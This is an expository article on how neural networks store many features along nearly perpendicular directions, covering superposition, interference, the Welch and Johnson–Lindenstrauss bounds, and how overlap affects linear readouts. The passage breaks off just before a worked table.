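# Quasi-orthogonal feature directions in neural networks: how features share a space and what their overlap costs

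## Features, directions and superposition

Quasi-orthogonal feature directions are nearly perpendicular directions along which a neural network stores separate pieces of information in one list of numbers. A list of m numbers has only m directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more fit if the angles only need to be close to 90°. A network can therefore represent more properties of its input than the list has numbers. This introduces a small error, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of what is stored along the others. The subject belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by examining their internal workings, where it matters because it affects how stored information can be read.

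### Activation vectors and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A standard choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, h, and the vector's length, m, is the layer's width or dimension. When the layer applies a function such as the ReLU to each entry separately, each entry is a neuron.

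A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to every possible input, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. This definition leaves open which properties count as features. Most of the current discussion builds on *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to one. The definition they had in mind while writing was roughly that a feature is a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron.

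Suppose now that each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, a vector that the network adds to h, scaled by the feature's strength fᵢ, whenever the feature is present. The activation vector is then a weighted sum, h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. Take a layer of only two neurons and three features:

- French, with direction w₁ = (1, 0)
- question, with direction w₂ = (0, 1)
- dogs, with direction w₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

A French text about dogs that contains no questions might have feature strengths 2, 0 and 1. Its activation vector is 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

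The dot product compares two directions by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For w₁ and w₃ it is 1·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 0.6. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. All three directions here have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine, or overlap. The overlap is 0 between French and question, 0.6 between French and dogs (an angle of about 53°) and 0.8 between question and dogs (about 37°).

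The obvious way to read a feature is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction. For French this gives 2.6 instead of the true strength of 2, and the extra 0.6 comes from the dogs feature. For question it gives 0.8, although the text contains no question. These errors are called interference. Any rule for recovering feature values from h is called a readout, or decoder.

Overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 are very large, and they arise because three directions share a plane. In a wide layer, overlaps can be far smaller. A set of directions is quasi-orthogonal, for a stated tolerance ε, if no two of them overlap by more than ε in absolute value. With ε = 0.1, every pair must be at an angle between about 84° and 96°. The largest absolute overlap between any two directions in the set is called its coherence.

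Interference also requires other features to be active at the same time. If the text had not mentioned dogs, the French reading would have been exactly right. Sparsity, the condition that only a few features (k of the d) are active on any one input, therefore matters a great deal in what follows. Language seems to be sparse in this sense. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with modest public profiles, themselves included. Language models contain information about them, but their names presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or fragments of words).

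### The linear representation hypothesis

The example assumed that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. For trained networks, this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the activation vector for an input x as h(x) ≈ Σ ρⱼ(x)wⱼ, where ρⱼ(x) is the value of an interpretable property, such as whether x is in French, and wⱼ is the direction for that property. The hypothesis is only that these values are represented linearly. Computing them may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

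There are decent reasons to expect that features often lie along directions. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, and the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the one for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The architecture also favors directions, because a layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. Other formats would generally take more computation to read.

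The evidence for linear features is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear readouts fitted to labelled examples, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes had to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network did represent the board state linearly, but in terms of a feature that the experimenters had not tried first. Results also depend on the test data. One well-known set of word embeddings had 75% accuracy on an early analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

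Some features do not seem to be single directions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which no single direction can capture. Counterexamples like this refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it never covered the counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They also want it to specify whether the feature can be read from h or whether later layers use it, because a successful probe establishes only that it can be read.

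The hypothesis also combines ideas that can hold separately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms, and Garg and colleagues make it precise by distinguishing linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that h is a weighted sum of directions. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, the dot product of h with some vector gives the feature's value to within a small error. Accessibility is the stronger condition and guaranteeing it takes a wider layer, but Elhage and colleagues wrote as though representation implied it.

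Studying overlapping directions doesn't require every feature in a network to be linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a claim about particular features requires only those features to be linear. The circular representation of weekdays is a problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a network's contents, but it doesn't affect a claim about the features for French and dogs.

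### What counts as superposition

Superposition, loosely, is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Prieto and colleagues give a stricter definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if:

- interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set
- recoverability: a single decoder gets back the value of every feature in the set, to within a stated tolerance

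R² measures how well the decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error on the feature to the feature's variance, so perfect recovery scores 1 and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. Every feature in the set must score at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

Whether features can be recovered from h depends on which ones are active together, as the two-neuron layer shows. Its activation vector (2.6, 0.8) came from French at strength 2 and dogs at strength 1, but French at 2.6 and question at 0.8, without dogs, would have produced the same vector. No decoder can distinguish these two texts using h alone. If only one feature is ever active at a time, h always lies along one of the three directions and its length gives the strength, so two numbers are enough to recover three features perfectly. Real data fall somewhere between these cases. Because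 R² averages over inputs, a set of features can pass the test even if some combinations can't be recovered, provided that those combinations are rare.

The loose and strict definitions mostly agree, because m dimensions cannot hold more than m directions without at least one pair overlapping. But as Shi and colleagues note, counting directions does not show that the values can be recovered. Conversely, a set with no more features than dimensions can meet both conditions. If questions never occur, French and dogs still overlap by 0.6, yet both can be recovered exactly. Dividing the second entry of h by 0.8 gives dogs, and subtracting 0.6 times that value from the first entry gives French. Shi and colleagues therefore count the recoverable features per dimension separately. A count above 1 is the interesting case, since no perpendicular arrangement can reach it.

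Superposition does not require the overlaps between features to be small. Small trained networks sometimes place two features in exactly opposite directions, an overlap of −1, and a ReLU can still separate them as long as they are rarely active together. Quasi-orthogonality is one way to arrange features in superposition, and the natural one when there are very many features to fit.

### Polysemantic neurons

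A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is a leading explanation for such neurons, but an example from Shi and colleagues shows why polysemanticity and superposition are not the same thing.

Without the dog feature, French can lie along (1, 0) and question along (0, 1), so the first neuron responds only to French and the second only to questions. Turning both directions by 45° moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A French text of strength 1 then sets both neurons to 0.71, and a question sets them to −0.71 and 0.71. Each neuron now responds to both features, and someone who inspected the neurons one by one would call both polysemantic. The directions are still orthogonal, however, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A dot product with the turned French direction therefore still returns the strength of French exactly, regardless of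 the strength of the question feature, and turning the directions back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

Polysemanticity therefore depends on the choice of axes, but overlap between feature directions does not. Showing that a network's neurons respond to many unrelated things does not establish superposition without a further argument about the directions. Even the judgement that a neuron "responds to" a concept is less reliable than it seems. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who examined the inputs that most strongly activate neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often for both.

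The activation function is the reason to expect features to line up with neurons. A ReLU acts on each entry of a layer's activation vector separately, which makes that layer's axes special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no such axes, because one could rotate every embedding and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the network computes.

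### Inside a transformer

Both situations occur in a transformer, the architecture of most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account on the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Like a word embedding, the stream has no activation function acting on its entries one at a time, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

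Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The hidden units of the MLP are called MLP neurons. They have an activation function and hence a privileged basis. Interpretability researchers had largely turned away from these neurons because they considered them too polysemantic. That may have been premature, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the learned features meant to replace them.

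Those learned features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to estimate another network's feature directions, since these are not known in advance. From an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes a much longer list z = ReLU(Uh + b), then rebuilds h as Dz + c, where the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c are learned. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction. The entries of z are called latents, a neutral term, because it remains to be shown whether they match the network's own features.

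### Where the idea and its names came from

The mathematics behind superposition is older than its use on language models. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to images in 1996, describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Superposition describes a network's internal state in the same way, with feature directions as the dictionary.

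The idea of a distributed representation comes from neuroscience and early neural network research. Elhage and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the term using the example of four shapes in four colours. A fully local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. One distributed code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour, which splits each object into independent features. Another uses only four on-off neurons, whose 2⁴ = 16 patterns are enough to label every object. Only the on-off code resembles superposition, since it represents more items than it has neurons.

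The earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of was by Sanjeev Arora and others, who proposed that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training small ReLU networks on artificial features, which let them check how the networks represented each known feature. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. With sparse data, it stored additional features along overlapping directions. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers have worked on that question since. Interest still grew quickly. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by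 the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

The vocabulary for nearly perpendicular vectors developed separately. Kainen and Kůrková, in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, trace the concept to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, before 1991, and the phrase "quasiorthogonal sets" to a 1992 paper by Hecht-Nielsen and Kůrková. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) uses "almost orthogonal" and "ε-orthogonal" for the same property, and *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) applies "almost orthogonal" to the concept directions of language models. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, use "partial" more loosely. They describe orthogonality in language models as partial and write of "partial quasi-orthogonality", meaning directions close to perpendicular with some overlap. None of these terms implies extra dimensions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains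 that a layer with ten thousand nearly perpendicular directions in a thousand dimensions still has a thousand dimensions.

*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) uses "partial orthogonality" in a different sense. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a third if they are exactly perpendicular after the part of each that lies along the third is removed. The intuition is that "eggplant" and "tomato" are related mostly because both are vegetables. For example, suppose the two words are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and "vegetable" is (0, 0, 1). The two word vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is far too high to count as nearly perpendicular by any ordinary standard. Removing the vegetable part leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular.

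## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space

Quasi-orthogonal directions may overlap by up to a tolerance ε. When ε = 0, at most m of them fit in m dimensions. When ε is positive, the limit can rise slightly or enormously, depending on m and ε together. Nobody knows the exact maximum for the widths of real networks, because finding it is a version of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. They have proved lower bounds on the maximum and much larger upper bounds. The simplest lower bound comes from choosing directions at random.

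### The overlap of two random directions

Let u be a fixed unit vector and v a unit vector chosen at random, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their overlap u · v, so we can take u = (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap is then v₁, the first entry of v. The squares of v's m entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of v₁² is 1/m. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore 1/√m.

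The typical overlap is 0.71 in two dimensions, which is far from perpendicular, but only 0.036 in 768 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of the language models LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of about 89°. A large overlap is unlikely in high dimensions because it would require much of v's length to lie in one particular entry, and a random vector's length is usually spread over all of them.

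A typical value doesn't exclude occasional large overlaps, so the argument also needs the chance of a bad pair. In many dimensions v₁ follows something close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√m. An overlap of ε is then ε√m standard deviations from zero, and the tails of a bell curve beyond t standard deviations contain at most 2exp(−t²/2) of the probability. Putting t = ε√m gives

P(|u · v| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−mε²/2).

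This inequality holds exactly for random directions, whereas the bell curve is only an approximation. With m = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance that a pair exceeds it is at most 2.6 in a billion.

### From one pair to many

Now draw d directions independently. They form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair is bad cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate pairs, a fact that probabilists call the union bound. That sum is at most d(d − 1)exp(−mε²/2), which is below 1 whenever

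d ≤ exp(mε²/4).

If the chance of failure is below 1, some draw must succeed, so a quasi-orthogonal set of this size exists. For m = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24, so about 28,000 directions are guaranteed to fit.

Showing that a set of nearly perpendicular directions exists is weaker than showing that a particular random draw will produce one. *Blessing of dimensionality* distinguishes the two claims and shows that both hold for exponentially large sets. Here, drawing a tenth as many directions, 2,800, is enough to reduce the bound on failure to about 1%, because the bound grows with the square of the number of directions, d.

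Drawing everything at once is also a wasteful way to build a set, since a single bad pair spoils the whole draw. Suppose instead that someone adds directions one at a time, always picking one within tolerance of all the earlier ones. Each direction already in the set rules out at most a fraction 2exp(−mε²/2) of the possible directions, so there is room for another until the set has at least ½exp(mε²/2) members. This is a version of the Gilbert–Varshamov argument from coding theory, and it roughly squares the guarantee. For m = 4,096 the numbers are:

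| Tolerance ε | Allowed angles | Guarantee from one random draw | Guarantee from adding one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° to 92.9° | about 13 | about 84 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° to 95.7° | about 28,000 | about 390 million |
| 0.2 | 78.5° to 101.5° | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 2 × 10³⁵ |

The top row falls below 4,096, although that many exactly perpendicular directions fit at any tolerance. Both arguments use only the chance of a bad pair, not the existence of perpendicular axes, so a low guarantee doesn't mean that few directions fit.

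At small tolerances, an explicit construction gives many more directions than a random draw guarantees. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose columns are mutually perpendicular, and one exists for every size that is a power of two, including 4,096. Dividing the columns of that matrix by 64 gives 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors whose entries are all ±1/64. Each vector overlaps each coordinate axis by exactly 1/64 in absolute value. Together, the vectors and the axes make 8,192 directions with a coherence of 1/64, or about 0.016, while a random draw guarantees only one direction at that tolerance.

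Simulations support the same conclusion. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* compares random sampling, random projection from a larger space, and a procedure that starts with random vectors and gradually pushes them apart. Its best result in 768 dimensions was 8,000 directions with no overlap above 0.082. At that limit, the number guaranteed by adding directions one at a time is below ten. In 2,048 dimensions, 8,000 directions fitted with no overlap above 0.053.

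### Are there "exponentially many"?

Discussions of superposition often mention that exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wrote that an n-dimensional space has room for exp(n) "almost orthogonal" vectors. This is correct about how the number grows at a fixed tolerance. Doubling the dimension squares the number of directions guaranteed by a random draw, so 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions become almost 800 million in 8,192.

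The exponent is proportional to mε², so halving the tolerance ε reduces the guaranteed number of directions to its fourth root. Halving it twice takes the number from 6 × 10¹⁷ to 28,000 and then to 13. At a width of 4,096, a random draw guarantees more directions than dimensions only if ε is above about 0.09. Adding directions one at a time lowers this threshold to about 0.066.

The growth depends on holding the tolerance fixed. If a wider network also needs smaller overlaps, some or all of the growth disappears. When ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, mε² stays constant and so do both guarantees. Whether a network can tolerate overlaps of 0.1 depends on how many features are active together and how it reads them, so geometry alone doesn't determine which row of the table applies. The existence of so many directions also doesn't show that training finds them.

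### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The usual citation for "exponentially many" is a result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. It concerns compressing a set of points into fewer dimensions. For any N points and any distortion δ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into m dimensions that multiplies every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, provided that

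m ≥ C ln(N)/δ²

for some constant C. The number of dimensions that the points started in does not matter.

Obtaining nearly perpendicular directions from this lemma takes a few steps:

1. Start with d perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions, and add the origin as another point.
2. Apply the map, which sends each vector to some yᵢ in m dimensions. Because the origin is one of the points, every squared length ‖yᵢ‖² stays between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.
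3. Write the dot product in terms of lengths and distances, as yᵢ · yⱼ = ½(‖yᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The squared distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 2, so after the map it is between 2(1 − δ) and 2(1 + δ). The dot product is then at most 2δ in absolute value.
4. Rescale every yᵢ to unit length. The overlaps are now at most 2δ/(1 − δ).

Since the lemma allows N to be exponential in m, the number of directions can be exponential too. This does not make room for more directions than the other arguments do, because the standard proof projects the points onto a random subspace and relies on the same concentration of overlaps near zero. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* therefore warns against multiplying the exponential factors from the different arguments as if they were independent.

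The lemma greatly underestimates how many directions fit. Published versions have constants of 8, 16, 20 and even 200. With C = 8, m = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the distortion δ has to be about 0.048, and the lemma guarantees only two directions, whereas a single random draw gives 28,000. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* does a similar calculation for 768 dimensions and gets about 13 directions at a tolerance of roughly a third, even though the 768 coordinate axes are perfectly perpendicular. The guarantee is weak partly because the constants are crude and partly because the lemma preserves the distances within any set of points, which is more than this problem requires.

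For that more general task, the dependence on ln(N)/δ² is essentially the best possible. Larsen and Nelson proved that some sets of points need this many dimensions, up to a constant factor, as long as δ is not extremely small. *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* (Alon and Klartag, 2016) gives another proof by counting bits. Recording every dot product among N points to within δ can require on the order of N ln(N)/δ² bits. Points in a space of much lower dimension need substantially fewer bits, so they cannot reproduce all those dot products.

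### Quasi-orthogonal dimension

*Quasiorthogonal dimension of Euclidean spaces* (Kainen and Kůrková, 1993) introduced the quasi-orthogonal dimension of a space, which is the largest number of unit vectors whose angles with one another all lie in a fixed interval centred on 90°. The paper's two main theorems concern the exponential growth and robustness of this dimension.

Allowing a very small overlap between vectors does not let a space hold more of them than exact perpendicularity does. To see why, suppose that m + 1 unit vectors w₁, w₂, … in m dimensions all had overlaps smaller than 1/m in absolute value. Because there are more vectors than dimensions, some combination c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … with at least one nonzero coefficient equals zero. Let cᵣ be the coefficient largest in absolute value, and take the dot product of the whole combination with wᵣ. The vector wᵣ contributes cᵣ. The other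 m vectors each contribute less than |cᵣ|/m in absolute value, so together they contribute less than |cᵣ| and cannot cancel cᵣ. The dot product is therefore not zero, which contradicts the combination being zero. In 4,096 dimensions, any tolerance below 1/4,096 (about 0.00024) leaves the maximum at exactly 4,096 vectors.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Above that threshold extra directions may fit, but they bring a minimum amount of overlap with them. The calculation uses the Gram matrix, the table of all dot products between the directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix W, the Gram matrix is G = WᵀW. The three features of the two-neuron layer, French (1, 0), question (0, 1) and dogs (0.6, 0.8), have the Gram matrix

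| | French | question | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| question | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| dogs | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1 because each direction has length 1. The squares of the other entries add up to a total squared overlap of 2 × (0.36 + 0.64) = 2, which counts each pair twice.

For d unit vectors in m dimensions, with d at least m, this total can never be less than d(d − m)/m. The proof, which Shi and colleagues give in a few lines, uses the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which G stretches vectors along certain perpendicular axes:

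1. The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is d.
2. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.
3. If at most m numbers add up to d, their squares add up to at least d²/m. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the minimum occurs when there are m of them and they are all equal.
4. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. The squared entries of G therefore add up to at least d²/m.
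5. The diagonal accounts for d of this. What remains is at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For three directions in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The French, question and dogs arrangement exceeds this minimum because its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, and the two nonzero ones are unequal. Placing the three directions at 120° to each other makes every overlap −0.5 and the eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which gives the minimum total of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

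An arrangement that reaches the minimum is a unit-norm tight frame, defined by WWᵀ = (d/m)I, where I is the identity matrix. Its directions cover the space evenly, which means that the squared dot products of any unit vector with all the directions add up to d/m.

Directions can cover a space evenly even when some of them overlap heavily. For example, listing each of the 4,096 coordinate axes twice gives 8,192 directions that form a tight frame, but each has an overlap of 1 with its duplicate. The axes together with the Hadamard columns also form a tight frame with the same total squared overlap of 8,192, but no single overlap exceeds 0.016. The total is fixed, but an arrangement can concentrate it in a few pairs or spread it over millions. Only the spread-out arrangement is quasi-orthogonal. Small trained networks often concentrate the overlap instead, using pairs of opposite directions.

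Dividing the minimum total by the number of entries off the diagonal, d(d − 1), gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of that average, so

coherence ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, published in 1974. The three directions at 120° meet it exactly, since √(1/(2 × 2)) = 0.5. For 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.011, somewhat below the 0.016 that the Hadamard construction achieves.

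The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√m, however large d is. It doesn't limit the number of directions once ε is at least 1/√m, and is therefore compatible with exponentially large sets. It also shows how close random directions come to the lowest possible average squared overlap. Their total squared overlap averages d(d − 1)/m, and with ten times as many directions as dimensions, even a perfect arrangement reduces it by only about 10%. Careful placement can lower the worst overlap or move overlap to pairs where it does less harm, but it hardly changes the average.

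### Upper limits on the count

The same inequality limits the count when the tolerance is below 1/√m. If no overlap exceeds ε, the total squared overlap is at most d(d − 1)ε². Since it is also at least d(d − m)/m, rearranging gives

d ≤ m(1 − ε²)/(1 − mε²).

For m = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 6,900. At that tolerance the layer cannot hold even twice as many directions as it has dimensions, let alone exponentially many. As ε rises toward 1/64, the denominator approaches zero and the upper limit grows without bound.

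For larger tolerances, Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, extends the argument with a neat trick. Raise every entry of the Gram matrix to some power p. The diagonal entries stay at 1, while the others shrink from at most ε to at most εᵖ. The price is that the rank of the matrix, which for a Gram matrix is the number of dimensions that the directions span, can grow from m to as much as the binomial coefficient "m + p − 1 choose p". A large enough p makes the entries so small that the simple limit applies again, now with the larger rank in place of m. Choosing p well leads to Alon's bound,

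m ≥ c ln(d)/(ε² ln(1/ε)),

for some constant c > 0 and any ε from 1/√d up to 1/2. Any layer that holds d directions at tolerance ε must be at least this wide.

*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates this as an upper limit on the number of directions, with d at most 2 to the power Cmε² log(1/ε) for another constant C. The guarantees from random directions had an exponent proportional to mε². The exponents of the two bounds therefore differ only by a factor of log(1/ε) and constants, which mathematicians regard as close.

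For m = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, Alon's trick with p = 110 gives an upper bound of about 10²²⁰ directions, while adding directions one at a time guarantees about 4 × 10⁸. The upper bound rules out a literal reading of exp(n), because e⁴⁰⁹⁶ is about 10¹⁷⁷⁹. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* uses a more obvious method, dividing the surface area of the sphere by the area that each direction needs around it, and obtains a looser bound of 7 × 10⁷¹¹ for the same case. With ε = 0, where the true maximum is 4,096, the area method still allows about 10⁶¹⁸. The area bounds are so loose because round caps in high dimensions leave almost the whole sphere uncovered, however they are arranged.

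### Directions, readable features and messages

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers mean by a layer's capacity. One is the number of directions that fit in the space, which is easy to confuse with the number of features the layer can represent at once.

Two different texts could produce the same activation vector in the two-neuron layer, even when the feature directions are spread as far apart as possible. Three directions in a plane are farthest apart at 120°, but then w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the activation vector is zero both when all three features are active at equal strength and when none are. The number of features that can be active together and still be told apart is usually far smaller than the number of directions available.

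Finite precision also limits the number of distinguishable activation vectors in a layer. If each entry lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be told apart, then each entry has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, and a vector of m entries has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ. With 256 values per entry and 4,096 entries, that is 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible vectors, or 32,768 bits. Specifying which 100 features out of a million are active takes only about 1,470 bits, so precision would not be the obstacle to storing this information.

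A large message count doesn't show that features are readable, though. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold the strengths of a million features by interleaving their decimal digits, and the message count would be infinite in one dimension. But a neuron in the next layer can compute only a weighted sum before its activation function, and no weighted sum could extract any one of those strengths.

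## How overlap becomes interference, and when a feature can still be read

How much overlap a network can tolerate depends on how it reads each feature. A linear readout of feature i is the dot product of the activation vector h and a weight vector vᵢ, which can differ from the feature's own direction.

A trained layer's activation vector also contains material that the weighted sum of features leaves out. Calling that remainder e, so that h = Σ fⱼwⱼ + e, Shi and colleagues split the reading into three parts:

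vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ · e

The three parts of the reading are the signal, the cross-talk and the residual (unrelated to the residual stream). Cross-talk is the interference. In the French text about dogs, the French reading of 2.6 consisted of a signal of 2, cross-talk of 0.6 from the dogs feature, and no residual. Making h longer or shorter does not reduce the interference relative to the signal, because it multiplies all three parts by the same factor.

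### The worst case and the typical case

Suppose each feature is read along its own direction, all directions have length 1, and there is no residual. Suppose also that at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1. Each active feature then adds at most the coherence μ to the cross-talk, so the total cannot exceed kμ. With 100 active features and a coherence of 0.1, the limit is 10, ten times the largest possible signal.

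This worst case can occur. If we multiply each of 100 perpendicular unit directions by 0.1 and add them up, the result has length 1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, and it overlaps each of the 100 directions by exactly 0.1. If a 101st feature used this direction, an input with the first 100 features at full strength and the 101st absent would give a reading of 10 for the absent feature.

It takes a conspiracy of overlaps to do this, since all of them must be as large as allowed and have the same sign. For random directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. Each overlap has an average of zero and an average square of 1/m. The overlaps with one fixed direction are independent, so for k active features of unit strength the average squares add up to k/m, and the typical cross-talk is √(k/m). With k = 100 and m = 4,096 it is 10/64, or about 0.16. (It is easy to mix up the two calculations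 by putting the coherence into the square-root formula. That gives √100 × 0.1 = 1, about six times too much.)

Typical cross-talk of 0.16 is small compared with a signal of 1, but a layer may hold many features. Suppose it holds a million, of which 100 are present, and a reading above 0.5 counts as "present". For an absent feature, that threshold is 3.2 standard deviations away, and cross-talk exceeds it about 7 times in 10,000. About 690 absent features would then appear to be present, alongside the 100 that are. The expected number of missed features is about 0.07, because only 100 can be missed.

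Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out how wide a layer must be to avoid both kinds of error. If the directions are random and the set of k active features does not depend on them, then all d readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

For a million features, 100 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a width of about 15,300 dimensions. With the same number of features, tolerance and chance of failure, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can have 26 features active. The formula is somewhat cautious. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, Vompa found that a bell-curve estimate came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare.

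The residual adds to the error from cross-talk, and the readout has to tolerate both. If the two are independent, their average squares add, so a residual of 0.16 and cross-talk of 0.16 give a typical error of about 0.23. The random estimate doesn't account for errors that can build up over layers, or for inputs chosen deliberately to make the cross-talk terms line up.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

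*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features with overlapping directions. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to determine which one. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to distinguish the combination from, for example, one feature at double strength.

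Alternating interference is easier to handle than simultaneous interference. When two features overlap positively, a feature's reading is high if it is present and low if only the other one is, so a threshold can separate the two cases. If both are present, simultaneous interference raises the reading further. A network that must output a yes or no then has to give the same answer for the high and even higher readings while still rejecting the low one, which is harder to do with the usual activation functions.

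If two features are each present independently with probability p, alternating interference can occur when exactly one is present, with probability 2p(1 − p), and simultaneous interference when both are, with probability p². For p = 0.01, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature is roughly proportional to p. As features become rarer, the harm from alternating interference therefore shrinks about as fast as the benefit, while the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether overlap is worthwhile. Some features never occur together. For example, the same position in a text cannot complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so features for such phrases can share space unusually well.

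Features that vary in degree are harder to store this way than on-off features, because a weak reading may come from a weak feature or from cross-talk from another, strong feature. With a typical error of 0.16, a reading between 0 and 1 has only about six distinguishable levels.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to solve completely. Two features, each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single dimension. Their directions are 1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The overlap is −1, as far from perpendicular as possible.

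A ReLU readout takes ReLU(h) as its estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as its estimate of f₂. The best linear readout of f₁, measured by average squared error, is h/2 + p. The four possible inputs give:

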